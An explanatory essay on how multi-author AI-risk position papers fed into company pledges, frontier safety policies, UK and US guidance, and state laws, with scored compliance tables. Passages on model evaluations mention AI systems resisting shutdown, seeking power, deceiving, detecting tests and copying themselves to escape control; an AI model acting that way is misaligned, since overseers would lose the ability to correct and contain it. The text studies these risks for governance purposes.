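# How joint position papers on AI risk become company commitments and law

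## Joint position papers and how to trace their influence

A joint position paper on AI risk is a paper or statement that argues for a course of action and is signed by people from several organizations, usually in a personal capacity. The signatories tend to come from rival AI companies, universities, nonprofit research groups and, more recently, government institutes. The papers mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best existing ones, and the severe harm these models might do through misuse or by escaping their developers' control. Since 2018, such papers have proposed ideas that now appear in company pledges, government guidance and the laws of California, New York and the European Union. This similarity does not prove that the papers had any influence, which is harder to establish.

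*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), is an early example of a joint position paper. It grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counts 26 authors from 14 institutions. Three of them worked at OpenAI, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded its rival Anthropic. Others came from research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), a Washington think tank and a computer security company.

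Brundage and colleagues made four broad main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, researchers should let the possibility of misuse affect what they work on, the field should borrow practices from computer security, and a wider range of people should join the discussion. They also raised more concrete ideas that recur in later papers and rules: red teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses), risk assessment before publication, offering a model through a central service without handing over its technical details, and whistleblower protection. They called red teaming a priority for developers and framed the other ideas as questions for further research.

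### Who signs, and what the disclaimer means

By 2025, joint position papers involved much more of the industry. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) has 41 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Four other people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, are listed separately as "expert endorsers", who lent their names to the paper but did not write it.

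Miles Brundage's *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* illustrates some of the reasons for signing together. Brundage, the first author of the 2018 report, had by then spent more than six years at OpenAI. He expected to lose some information about the state of the art by leaving, but he observed that people often dismiss calls for urgency as hype when they come from industry. Company staff have inside knowledge and outsiders have no product to sell, so each group makes the other's signatures more persuasive. A personal signature also lets an employee argue for a rule that the employer has not accepted.

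Nearly every such paper has a disclaimer, but the wordings differ. The 2018 report has a note that not all workshop participants necessarily endorse all its findings. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) went further in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wrote that being one of the 24 listed authors implied neither agreement with every claim nor the backing of the author's organization, and that a contribution could consist of detailed feedback or taking part in a workshop on the draft. Korbak and colleagues (2025), by contrast, present their paper as the views of the individual authors, though not necessarily of their institutions. So a Google DeepMind employee's name on either paper doesn't commit the company to anything. On the 2025 paper it is evidence of what that person thinks, while on the 2023 paper it is evidence only that the person contributed.

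Even with the disclaimer, the employer may have influenced the text. Brundage describes a publication review system at OpenAI whose rules he helped write and eventually found too constraining. A paper by company staff may have gone through a similar review, and readers cannot see what it removed. A disclaimer also doesn't reveal who pays the authors. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes another multi-author policy paper for its authors' hidden industry ties, which are relevant to how far readers should trust joint papers.

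### From pledge to statute

A proposal that leaves the page can take several forms, and they differ most in who can do anything when a company ignores them.

The weakest is the voluntary commitment, a public pledge that no law obliges a company to make or keep. AI companies made such pledges to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures carry no penalties and often lack any monitoring, so a company can sign and then do nothing, or do part of what it promised in a way that outsiders cannot check. A consumer protection agency might conceivably treat a false promise as deception, but that would help misled customers rather than fix an unsafe model.

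The next step is the company's own frontier safety policy, a published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical version, in which the developer commits in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a specified threshold of dangerous capability. Such a policy is more specific than most pledges and shapes what staff do day to day. The company's managers and board enforce it, and they can also rewrite it.

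Government guidance is official advice without legal force, so officials cannot punish a company for disregarding it. Examples include China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Guidance gains force indirectly when later rule-makers build on it. Zhang and colleagues report that the Chinese framework is already the foundation for the country's work on technical standards.

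A code of practice is closer to law, because following its detailed measures can count as a way of meeting a legal duty. The main example is the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, issued in July 2025. Companies may decline to sign, but providers of the models with the most serious risks must then show by other, less convenient means that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the Act's duties for these models.

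A statute binds a company whether or not it agrees. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes a similar duty. In both states the attorney general can sue violators.

The ranking is rough, because a policy that a company takes seriously constrains it more than guidance it never reads. The levels also affect each other. When California requires a developer to follow its own framework, a voluntary document becomes enforceable, but the developer still writes most of the content, and a vague framework requires little of it.

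### Four kinds of evidence

Political scientists have worried for decades about how to show who influenced a policy. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, treats influence as a causal link between what an actor wanted and what happened, and reviews three ways of measuring it. Researchers can ask participants and observers who had influence, which measures reputation. They can compare the outcome with what the actor wanted, which measures success but not its cause. Or they can use process tracing, reconstructing the steps by which one event led to another. Process tracing suits small sets of well-documented cases, such as joint position papers.

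In an invented example, thirty researchers from four AI companies and several universities publish a paper in March recommending that outside testers get at least 20 working days with a new model before its release. In June one of the researchers joins a government safety office. In November the office issues guidance that developers should allow outside testers "at least 20 working days", and cites the paper in a footnote. This example has all four of the usual links between a paper and a rule: a citation, shared wording, timing, and a person who worked on the paper and then joined the office that issued the rule.

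Evidence of a paper's influence varies in strength. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts evidence by what passing or failing a test does to a hypothesis. A hypothesis must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing does not confirm it. A "smoking gun" confirms the hypothesis if found, but not finding one does not rule the hypothesis out. A "straw in the wind" only makes the hypothesis somewhat more or less likely. "Doubly decisive" evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, though Collier adds that definitive elimination is hard to achieve in social science.

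Timing is a hoop test, which means it can rule out a paper's influence but does little to prove it. If the office had settled on 20 days in January, before any of its staff could have seen the paper, the paper did not cause the choice. If the guidance came later, that proves very little, because in a busy field most decisions come after some related paper. The publication date can also be the wrong date to use, because ideas can spread before a paper is published. The Oxford workshop took place a year before the 2018 report appeared, and participants could have started sharing its ideas immediately.

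When someone who worked on a position paper joins an office that writes policy, the paper's ideas have a way to reach that office. But she may have spent her first months there on something unrelated, or the office may have hired her because it already agreed with her. The job change alone is weak evidence that the paper influenced the policy. The evidence is much stronger if records show that she drafted the passage in question.

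Citations are easy to misread as evidence of a paper's influence. A missing citation means little, because policy documents cite only a small share of research. A study summarized in *Sci2Pol* (2025) matched 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 with a global database of policy documents and found that only 3.9% had ever received a policy citation. In mathematics and computer science the share was 0.93%. Citations also take years to appear. Of the publications from 2010, 6.47% had one, compared with 0.78% of those from 2019. A citation shows that somebody knew of the paper, but the drafters may have added it to support a decision they had already made. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the research cited in public comments to AI regulators, can describe who cited what but not what effect the citations had, partly because many of the proposed rules never became regulation.

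Shared wording is the best of the four when the wording is distinctive. Legislators copy a great deal. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, start from the fact that few bills in the US Congress become law, but those that do often contain language from bills that failed. The method also works on a large scale. For *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin trained a classifier to find state bills that shared concepts or language with model bills drafted by business groups. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from these models between 1995 and 2013, under 1% of the total in each case. Tracing a single rule doesn't require a classifier. A stock phrase such as "appropriate safeguards" is no evidence of copying, an unusual number is some evidence,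 and a copied mistake is close to conclusive.

A common source for the paper and the rule could explain all four kinds of evidence. Suppose that 20 working days turns out to be the testing period in an old standard for banking software, which the researchers and the officials had both been using for years. The shared number is then almost no evidence of the paper's influence, and the footnote might be a courtesy to a new colleague. The case for influence would need evidence that the standard cannot explain, such as an office draft from May with a period of 10 days, changed to 20 in July with a marginal note referring to the paper. Researchers who study state legislation face the same problem. Political scientists observed in an article for LSE (2015) that most research on how policies spread considers only states borrowing from one another, although states may be copying an interest group's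 model bill. The laws of California and New York raise the same question, because they resemble both each other and policies that companies had published earlier.

Interviews can help, but Dür notes that lobbyists have reasons to overstate their influence and officials have reasons to deny it. An author's statement that a paper shaped a law is therefore weak evidence unless a document supports it. Dür also warns against concluding from a gap in the record that nothing happened, since the decisive conversation may have been private.

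### Four outcomes

It is usually easier to establish what happened to a proposal than why. A proposal is adopted if a later pledge, policy or rule applies substantially the same measure to substantially the same companies. It is weakened if it survives in a less demanding form than proposed, dropped if the later text leaves it out, and revived if it disappears at one stage and returns at another. The same proposal can have different outcomes in different texts, so each outcome applies only to a particular text at a particular date. In the invented case, the guidance adopts the 20 days, but a company weakens the proposal if its policy promises testers only "reasonable time". A statute might then drop the proposal by omitting testers altogether, and an amendment two years later might revive it by restoring the 20 days.

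A poor outcome does not show that the authors lacked influence. Their opponents may have wanted no rule at all, in which case even a weakened rule reflects the authors' influence. Dür gives an example from the oil industry, where a shipping forum fended off a European compensation fund it had strongly opposed. The researcher who studied the case still judged the forum not particularly influential, a conclusion that depended on how influence was measured.

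The 2018 report shows how these judgments work in practice. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and, citing the danger of misuse, released only a small version. According to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, the company said in May that it would publish the model in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* came with a legal agreement for sharing the model with selected partners. These steps resemble the report's ideas about assessing risk before publication and sharing some results only with trusted organizations. The timing fits, and the report had personal links to the company. Clark and Amodei were at OpenAI when they signed it, and Brundage joined the same year. The idea of limited release was also rare. An article in Lawfare found only a few sets of AI principles that explicitly accepted it,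 and named the 2018 report, OpenAI's own Charter and an assessment list by an EU expert group.

But OpenAI staff worked on two of those three texts, which is consistent with a common source. Brundage and colleagues had also noted that computer security and biotechnology already practised this kind of caution, so OpenAI could have borrowed it directly from those fields. Most likely, the same small circle of people produced both the report and the release plan, and the report helped them work out a view they would have acted on anyway. CSET reports that many machine learning researchers criticized the staged release as hype and as damaging to openness, while people in AI policy largely welcomed it. One company had adopted the idea for one model, but the field had not agreed on a general rule. Brundage and colleagues had expressly asked for a discussion and had set no standard, so it would be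 odd to call this outcome a weakened version of their proposal.

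## Verifiable claims and the White House commitments

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) examines how people outside an AI company could check what the company says about safety. This is a more practical question than that of the report on malicious use, which Brundage and Avin had led two years earlier with a smaller group. The 2020 report has 59 authors, including ten from OpenAI, five from Google and one from Intel. Most of the others worked at universities, think tanks and nonprofit groups. The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019, and under its disclaimer only the five lead authors necessarily endorse the whole text.

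By 2020 more than 80 AI organizations had published ethical principles, but nobody could reliably enforce them, and outsiders rarely had the information to tell whether a company followed them. Brundage and colleagues drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers rely on technology, norms, laws and institutions rather than on a manufacturer's publicity about safety. They wanted AI companies to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument. "Five outside specialists tested this model for two weeks and found these flaws" is such a claim, provided that somebody can confirm it, while "We take safety seriously" hardly qualifies. Verifiable claims would help users, regulators and academics. They would also help rival developers, because a company that can verify its competitors' precautions has less reason to cut corners for fear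 of falling behind.

### Ten mechanisms

Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations, one for each mechanism that could supply this evidence. Four of the mechanisms are institutional. In a third-party audit, an independent auditor gets confidential access to a company and checks whether its claims are accurate. Red teams look for flaws before real attackers find them. With bias and safety bounties, a company pays outsiders who report harmful behavior in its AI systems, as software companies do for reports of security bugs. In incident sharing, developers publish or pool accounts of their failures, anonymously if necessary, so that others know what to look for.

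The software mechanisms are audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving machine learning. An audit trail records the steps in a system's design, training and operation so that investigators can reconstruct an accident, much as they use an aircraft's flight recorder. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, which would give auditors more evidence than the outputs alone. Privacy-preserving machine learning techniques allow models to be trained or run without exposing personal data. In federated learning, for example, a shared model learns from data on many people's phones, and only updates to the model leave each phone.

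The remaining three concern hardware. A secure enclave isolates part of a computer, so that an intruder who controls the rest of the machine still cannot easily read the data or the model inside. High-precision compute measurement is a detailed count of the computing power a project used. An auditor who finds that a company has far more computing power than it reported using can ask what the rest was for. Public money for computing power would let academics, who have no financial stake in the answer, replicate and test companies' claims.

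Several of the requests were modest. There were no established methods for auditing AI systems and nobody had settled who would pay, so Brundage and colleagues asked only for a task force to research audits. They wanted at least one company to measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail, but expressly did not advocate requiring everyone to do so. They also acknowledged that verification has limits. Narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones such as safety, people may never check claims even when they can, and a company caught making a false claim may face no consequences if the people it harmed have little power. For these reasons, they thought regulation would still be necessary.

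### What the White House text kept

On July 21, 2023, seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), overlaps with some of the 2020 recommendations and omits others.

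| Mechanism | Recommendation in 2020 | Commitment in July 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | A task force to research how to conduct and fund them | Outside experts take part in red teaming; no audits | Dropped |
| Red teaming | Developers run exercises and share methods | Internal and external red teaming for major releases | Adopted |
| Bounties | Developers pilot them for bias and safety flaws | Bounties, contests or prizes, or AI systems added to existing bug bounties | Adopted for safety; no mention of bias |
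| Incident sharing | Developers share incidents with a broad audience | Companies "work toward" sharing information on risks with each other and governments | Weakened |
| Audit trails | Standards bodies develop requirements for safety-critical uses | None | Dropped |
| Interpretability | Developers and funders support research, especially for risk assessment and audits | Companies advance research, with no mention of audits | Adopted |
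| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers build and share tools, measured against common standards | A general pledge to advance privacy | Weakened |
| Secure hardware | Industry and academia develop security features for AI chips | Secure storage for unreleased models; no hardware features | Dropped |
| Compute measurement | At least one company measures one project in detail | None | Dropped |
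| Computing power for academics | Governments increase funding | None | Dropped |

The companies promised more on red teaming than the 2020 report had recommended. They agreed to draw on independent experts and to give significant attention to specified dangers, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and a model's ability to copy itself. But the pledges about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they covered no model already released at the time of signing. A company that stayed behind the leading developers could have kept releasing new models that the pledges never covered. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

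Some of the omissions are unsurprising. Brundage and colleagues addressed their recommendation on audit trails to standards bodies and the one on academic computing to governments, so neither belongs in a list of company promises. The lack of hardware measures is a little more revealing, because the companies did promise to protect their models from theft. They chose to do this by restricting staff access, watching for insider threats and storing the models securely, none of which gives outsiders a way to check.

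The most important omission is audits. Fortune (2023) observed at the time that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight, without details of who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. An outside red team looks for flaws in a model, while an auditor would also check whether the company had run the tests it described and reported the results honestly. Without an auditor, outsiders could not verify most of the commitments, which was the problem Brundage and colleagues had set out to solve. The main exception was a pledge to publish reports on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations and limitations.

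### Resemblance or influence

The evidence that the 2020 report shaped the commitments is weak. The report came out three years earlier, which is consistent with influence but is a long gap in this field. The White House text cites no research, though that means little in a short political document. OpenAI and Google, which signed the commitments in 2023, employed fifteen of the report's authors in 2020. Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI authors, was by 2023 at Anthropic, another signatory. But the White House text does not name its drafters, so these connections show only that the companies had people who knew the ideas.

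The main terms that the two texts share, red teaming and bug bounties, came from computer security. Brundage and colleagues explained that both were standard practice there when they recommended them, and the 2018 report had already made red teaming a priority. A White House official could have learned of both from any security specialist. The list of dangers for red teams does not appear in the 2020 recommendations and is closer to the work on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do severe harm.

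The bounty pledge is the best candidate for influence. It extends rewards from ordinary security bugs to "unsafe behaviors", as Brundage and colleagues had proposed. This is weak evidence, a "straw in the wind" in Collier's terms, because anyone familiar with bug bounties could have thought of it independently. The commitments on information sharing, interpretability and privacy only resemble the 2020 report's recommendations. Other commitments, such as watermarking AI-generated images and using AI to address climate change and cancer, match none of its ten recommendations. The report was clearly not the template for the commitments, though it may have been one of several sources.

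### Scoring the companies

Wang and colleagues tried to find out whether the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the White House's wording, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point if material it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of indicator and company. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

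The 16 companies averaged about 53%, with scores ranging from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices were already closer to the commitments.

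Companies scored highest on the pledge about watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2%. This figure is inflated because half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images and received the points by default. The eight that did make them still averaged about 84%, higher than the average for any other pledge.

Companies did worst on the pledge to secure model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run a copy. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The figures differ because the text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, while a detailed table gives it full marks. Both figures are lower than the average for any other pledge. Bounties and red teaming, the two mechanisms that had passed most fully from the 2020 report into the commitments,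 also scored poorly, at 34% and 35%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red teaming for all the dangers on the White House list.

OpenAI's result shows how the scoring works:

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 3 of 3 | |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | |
| Weight security | 2 of 3 | A program to detect insider threats |
| Bounties | 2 of 2 | |
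| Identifying AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | The model's limitations; its appropriate uses |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | Evidence of an empowered trust and safety team |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Initiatives to help citizens understand AI |
| Total | 25 of 30 (83.3%) | |

Each indicator has the same weight, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as bounties, with two. If the eight commitments counted equally instead, OpenAI would score 85% and the average company 49%. The ranking at the top would change little, but the exact percentages depend on choices that the White House text did not settle.

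A company could keep a promise and still miss the point for it. OpenAI, for example, may have had a program to detect insider threats but not disclosed it, perhaps for good security reasons. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did. Apple signed only five months before the cutoff, which partly explains its low score. Scores could also be too high, because the researchers relied on the companies' own accounts. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

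The scores therefore measure how much evidence of compliance a company has published, which is only loosely related to how safe its models are. They also cannot show what the commitments changed. For instance, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but companies would do that anyway to sell their products.

In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of progress on red teaming and watermarks, but less on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reporting. Asking companies directly could turn up information they had not published, but she still depended on what they chose to tell her.

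### Where the commitments stand now

The 2023 commitments have no fixed end date. The companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but the text does not specify whose regulations count or who decides. California's Senate Bill 53 is about catastrophic risk, so it overlaps with only some of the eight pledges. President Trump rescinded President Biden's later executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the commitments. They appear to remain as promises that no government office monitors.

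In early 2025 Anthropic removed the commitments from its website. A watchdog group, The Midas Project, noticed the change, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Clark then said the company still intended to honor them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic updated its page on voluntary commitments in July 2026. Under the descriptions of its practices, the page lists related pledges, including those to the G7 and the Seoul summit, but not the July 2023 commitments, though the company may well be keeping them.

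Audits have since returned, both in state law and in a new voluntary accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first to sign the White House commitments in 2023, are not among its signatories. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company agreed to work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether its internal controls are working. A committee of the company's board will then evaluate the auditor's reports.

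The accord revives the idea of third-party audits and goes further than the task force that Brundage and colleagues requested. It still falls short of what they had in mind, because a company could pass an audit of its internal controls while outsiders remained unable to check its claims about a particular model. The accord is also no easier to enforce than its predecessor. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The signatories did leave open turning the steps into law, as the Biden White House had hoped to do with the 2023 commitments.

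## Evaluating models for extreme risks

The White House list of dangers for red teams had a recent precedent. Two months before the companies made their commitments, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for the ability to cause very large-scale harm. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic. The other eight came from universities and nonprofit groups. Clark and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge, had also helped write the 2018 and 2020 reports.

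Both the paper and the White House list include weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The companies could have learned of these dangers elsewhere, though. OpenAI and Anthropic knew about self-copying because the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had already tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could do it.

Shevlane and colleagues used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society and politics. They cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Very few existing tests were designed to assess risks on that scale.

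Shevlane and colleagues proposed two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations check what harm a model could do, whether through misuse or by acting against its developer's intent. Alignment evaluations check whether the model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown, seeking power or pursuing long-term goals that nobody gave it. A model that could break into a bank's network, but never does so uninvited and refuses when a criminal asks, has a dangerous capability without the harmful tendency. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to start by assuming that a model will be misused or is misaligned. If its capabilities would then be enough for extreme harm, the developer should treat it as highly dangerous and release it only with very strong controls and very strong evidence that it will behave as intended.

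### From test results to decisions

Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluation results to affect what companies train, release, disclose and protect. Before a large training run, a developer would test earlier and smaller models for warning signs and try to forecast what the new model could do. It would repeat the tests at intervals during the run. If the results were worrying enough, it would delay or pause training, work out what had gone wrong, and then change the method or settle for a weaker model. Companies could prepare for this by having other work ready for the idle computers and by not promising customers a particular model on a particular date.

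Before release, the developer would decide whether the model was safe to release and which safeguards it needed, and would then widen access gradually. The developer would keep testing after release, because users discover new capabilities and the model keeps being updated. Even internal use might require tests first, since a coding assistant could introduce subtle flaws into the company's software. The developer would also report worrying results to other companies or regulators, and let outsiders criticize its risk assessment before release. The developer's security would have to guard against outside attackers, its own staff and the model itself.

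The company's own researchers would do much of the testing, because they know the model best and have the most access to it. Outside researchers would look for problems the company had missed, and independent auditors would judge whether to go ahead. Eventually, a risky training run might need an auditor's or regulator's approval.

OpenAI slowed some of its model training in 2026. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tested a forthcoming model, Astra, in early August and could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement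 learning run was still on hold on August 18 while staff tested smaller ones. The slowdown was close to what Shevlane and colleagues had recommended. But OpenAI also cited a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether the test results alone would have led to the slowdown.

The paper ends by asking developers to fund research on tests for extreme risks, write internal policies for running the tests and acting on the results, give outside researchers access to models, and help educate policymakers. It suggests that policymakers could track dangerous capabilities and progress in alignment, invest in outside testing, require external audits of highly capable models, and state in regulation that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed.

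Many developers have done at least some of their part. Twelve had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. It began as the testing team of the Alignment Research Center, where the paper's co-author Paul Christiano worked, so the paper and the policies partly share an origin.

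### What happened to the nine capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities and called the list non-exhaustive. The table below compares it with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, April version) to show which dangers companies still single out. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework.

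The three companies use different labels. Anthropic and OpenAI set capability thresholds. OpenAI sets them only for "tracked" categories, and has separate "research" categories for dangers that it is still studying or that could undermine its safeguards. Google DeepMind has "critical" levels for severe harm and lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm.

The last column is a guide to what the law adds. It draws on a separate document that OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 on how the company meets the EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53. The column reflects one company's reading of both sets of rules together, so it doesn't show which of them requires a particular item.

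| Capability in 2023 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | OpenAI, for the EU and California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | No threshold | Tracked | Critical level | Named |
| Deception | Part of misalignment threshold | Part of a research category | Part of "stealth" tracked level | Not named |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No threshold | Removed in 2025 | Critical level, marked exploratory | Named |
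| Political strategy | No threshold | None | None | Not named |
| Weapons acquisition | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological tracked; nuclear and radiological in research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Named |
| Long-horizon planning | Part of misalignment threshold | Research category | No separate level | Not named |
| AI development | Threshold | Tracked | Critical levels | Not named |
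| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and of whether it is in a test) | No separate threshold | No separate category | Tracked level, together with stealth | Not named |
| Self-proliferation (escaping, copying itself and paying its own way) | No separate threshold | Research category | No separate level | Not named |

OpenAI's document for regulators also names "loss of control", which could include deception, planning and self-proliferation.

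Weapons and AI development are the only two dangers that all three companies still list separately. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve policies from across the industry, eleven named chemical or biological weapons, ten named cyberattacks, six named AI research, two named manipulation and none named political strategy.

Cyber-offense's place on the list is less secure than it appears from these counts. METR listed cyber operations among the risks that Anthropic's policy covered in 2025, but the July 2026 version has no threshold for them. Anthropic may still test for them, since it handles legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents.

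OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety policy in April 2025, explaining that it did not fit the policy's definition of severe harm and that many of its challenges needed society-wide solutions. The company kept its rules against using its products for political manipulation. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had added manipulation to its framework by the end of 2025. The first version, from May 2024, did not include it among its domains, as summarized in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. In 2026, OpenAI included "harmful manipulation", which is much the same subject as persuasion, in its document for regulators to meet legal requirements.

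Company frameworks cover political strategy less than any other capability in the paper. Shevlane and colleagues used the term for the planning and social understanding needed to gain and use political influence, and they suggested scores in forecasting competitions as one measure. The nearest current category is Google DeepMind's manipulation level, which concerns a model that changes people's beliefs and behavior. It would not cover a model that helped a faction plan a takeover without manipulating anyone. None of the three companies explains the omission, but OpenAI's criteria may explain it. OpenAI requires a tracked danger to be measurable and its harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy, whereas political influence is hard to measure and often builds up slowly.

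Anthropic's first policy treated self-proliferation, a model's ability to replicate autonomously, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company downgraded it to a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer thought the levels of this ability it had first considered required those safeguards.

These overlaps are weak evidence that the paper influenced the policies. Almost any list of catastrophic dangers would include weapons and cyberattacks. "Situational awareness" is more distinctive, but Shevlane and colleagues took it from earlier research on alignment. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage. The same figure appears in the paper, which two OpenAI employees had signed, but such a round number could easily be a coincidence.

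### British and American guidance

The evidence of the paper's influence is better in Britain. In October 2023, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which suggests nine groups of practices for frontier developers. Six correspond to the White House commitments. The practices on testing follow much the same sequence as the paper: developers test earlier models before training a new one, repeat the tests during and after training, and continue after release.

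The British guidance also describes what alignment evaluations should look for in words close to the paper's. Shevlane and colleagues wrote of a model's "propensity to harmfully apply its capabilities", while the guidance has "propensities to apply their capabilities" in ways that neither users nor developers want. The government thanked the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for their contributions, and each had employed at least one of the paper's authors. None of the guidance's seven footnotes cites the paper, although one cites *Frontier AI Regulation*. Given the timing, wording and personal links, the authors' ideas probably reached the officials, but they may have done so through comments on drafts rather than the paper itself.

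The guidance is more specific about outside testing than the paper is. It recommends giving evaluators enough time, versions of the model without safeguards, and the means to train the model further. But the government called the guidance a "potential menu" and did not require companies to adopt any of it.

It also replaced "alignment" with the vaguer term "controllability". Its only example of a controllability problem is a model's ability to copy and run itself on other computers, which is a capability the model might have but never try to use. A company that followed the example literally would run another dangerous capability evaluation and learn little about the model's tendencies.

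The UK government's website now labels the guidance as a publication of the Sunak government, which left office in 2024. Google DeepMind still cited the guidance in its April 2026 policy.

The UK government also launched a testing body, the AI Safety Institute, at its AI summit in November 2023. Participating governments planned to share test results where they could do so safely. Jade Leung, one of the paper's two OpenAI authors, had joined the team in October and later became the institute's chief technology officer, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes red teaming and automated question sets, which can be broad but shallow. In its first year or so, the institute published results for four language models and tested several others before release. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

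The UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI. This addresses the paper's suggestion that governments track dangerous capabilities. It addresses the suggestion of mandatory audits less fully, because a government can understand a danger without having the power to stop a release.

The British institute also agreed to work with its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and the two started joint testing. The American institute, part of the standards agency NIST, wrote its own guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second public draft (2025) followed comments from more than 70 experts and added an appendix on how to evaluate models. Markus Anderljung, another author of the 2023 paper, had signed comments on the first draft with colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of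 AI.

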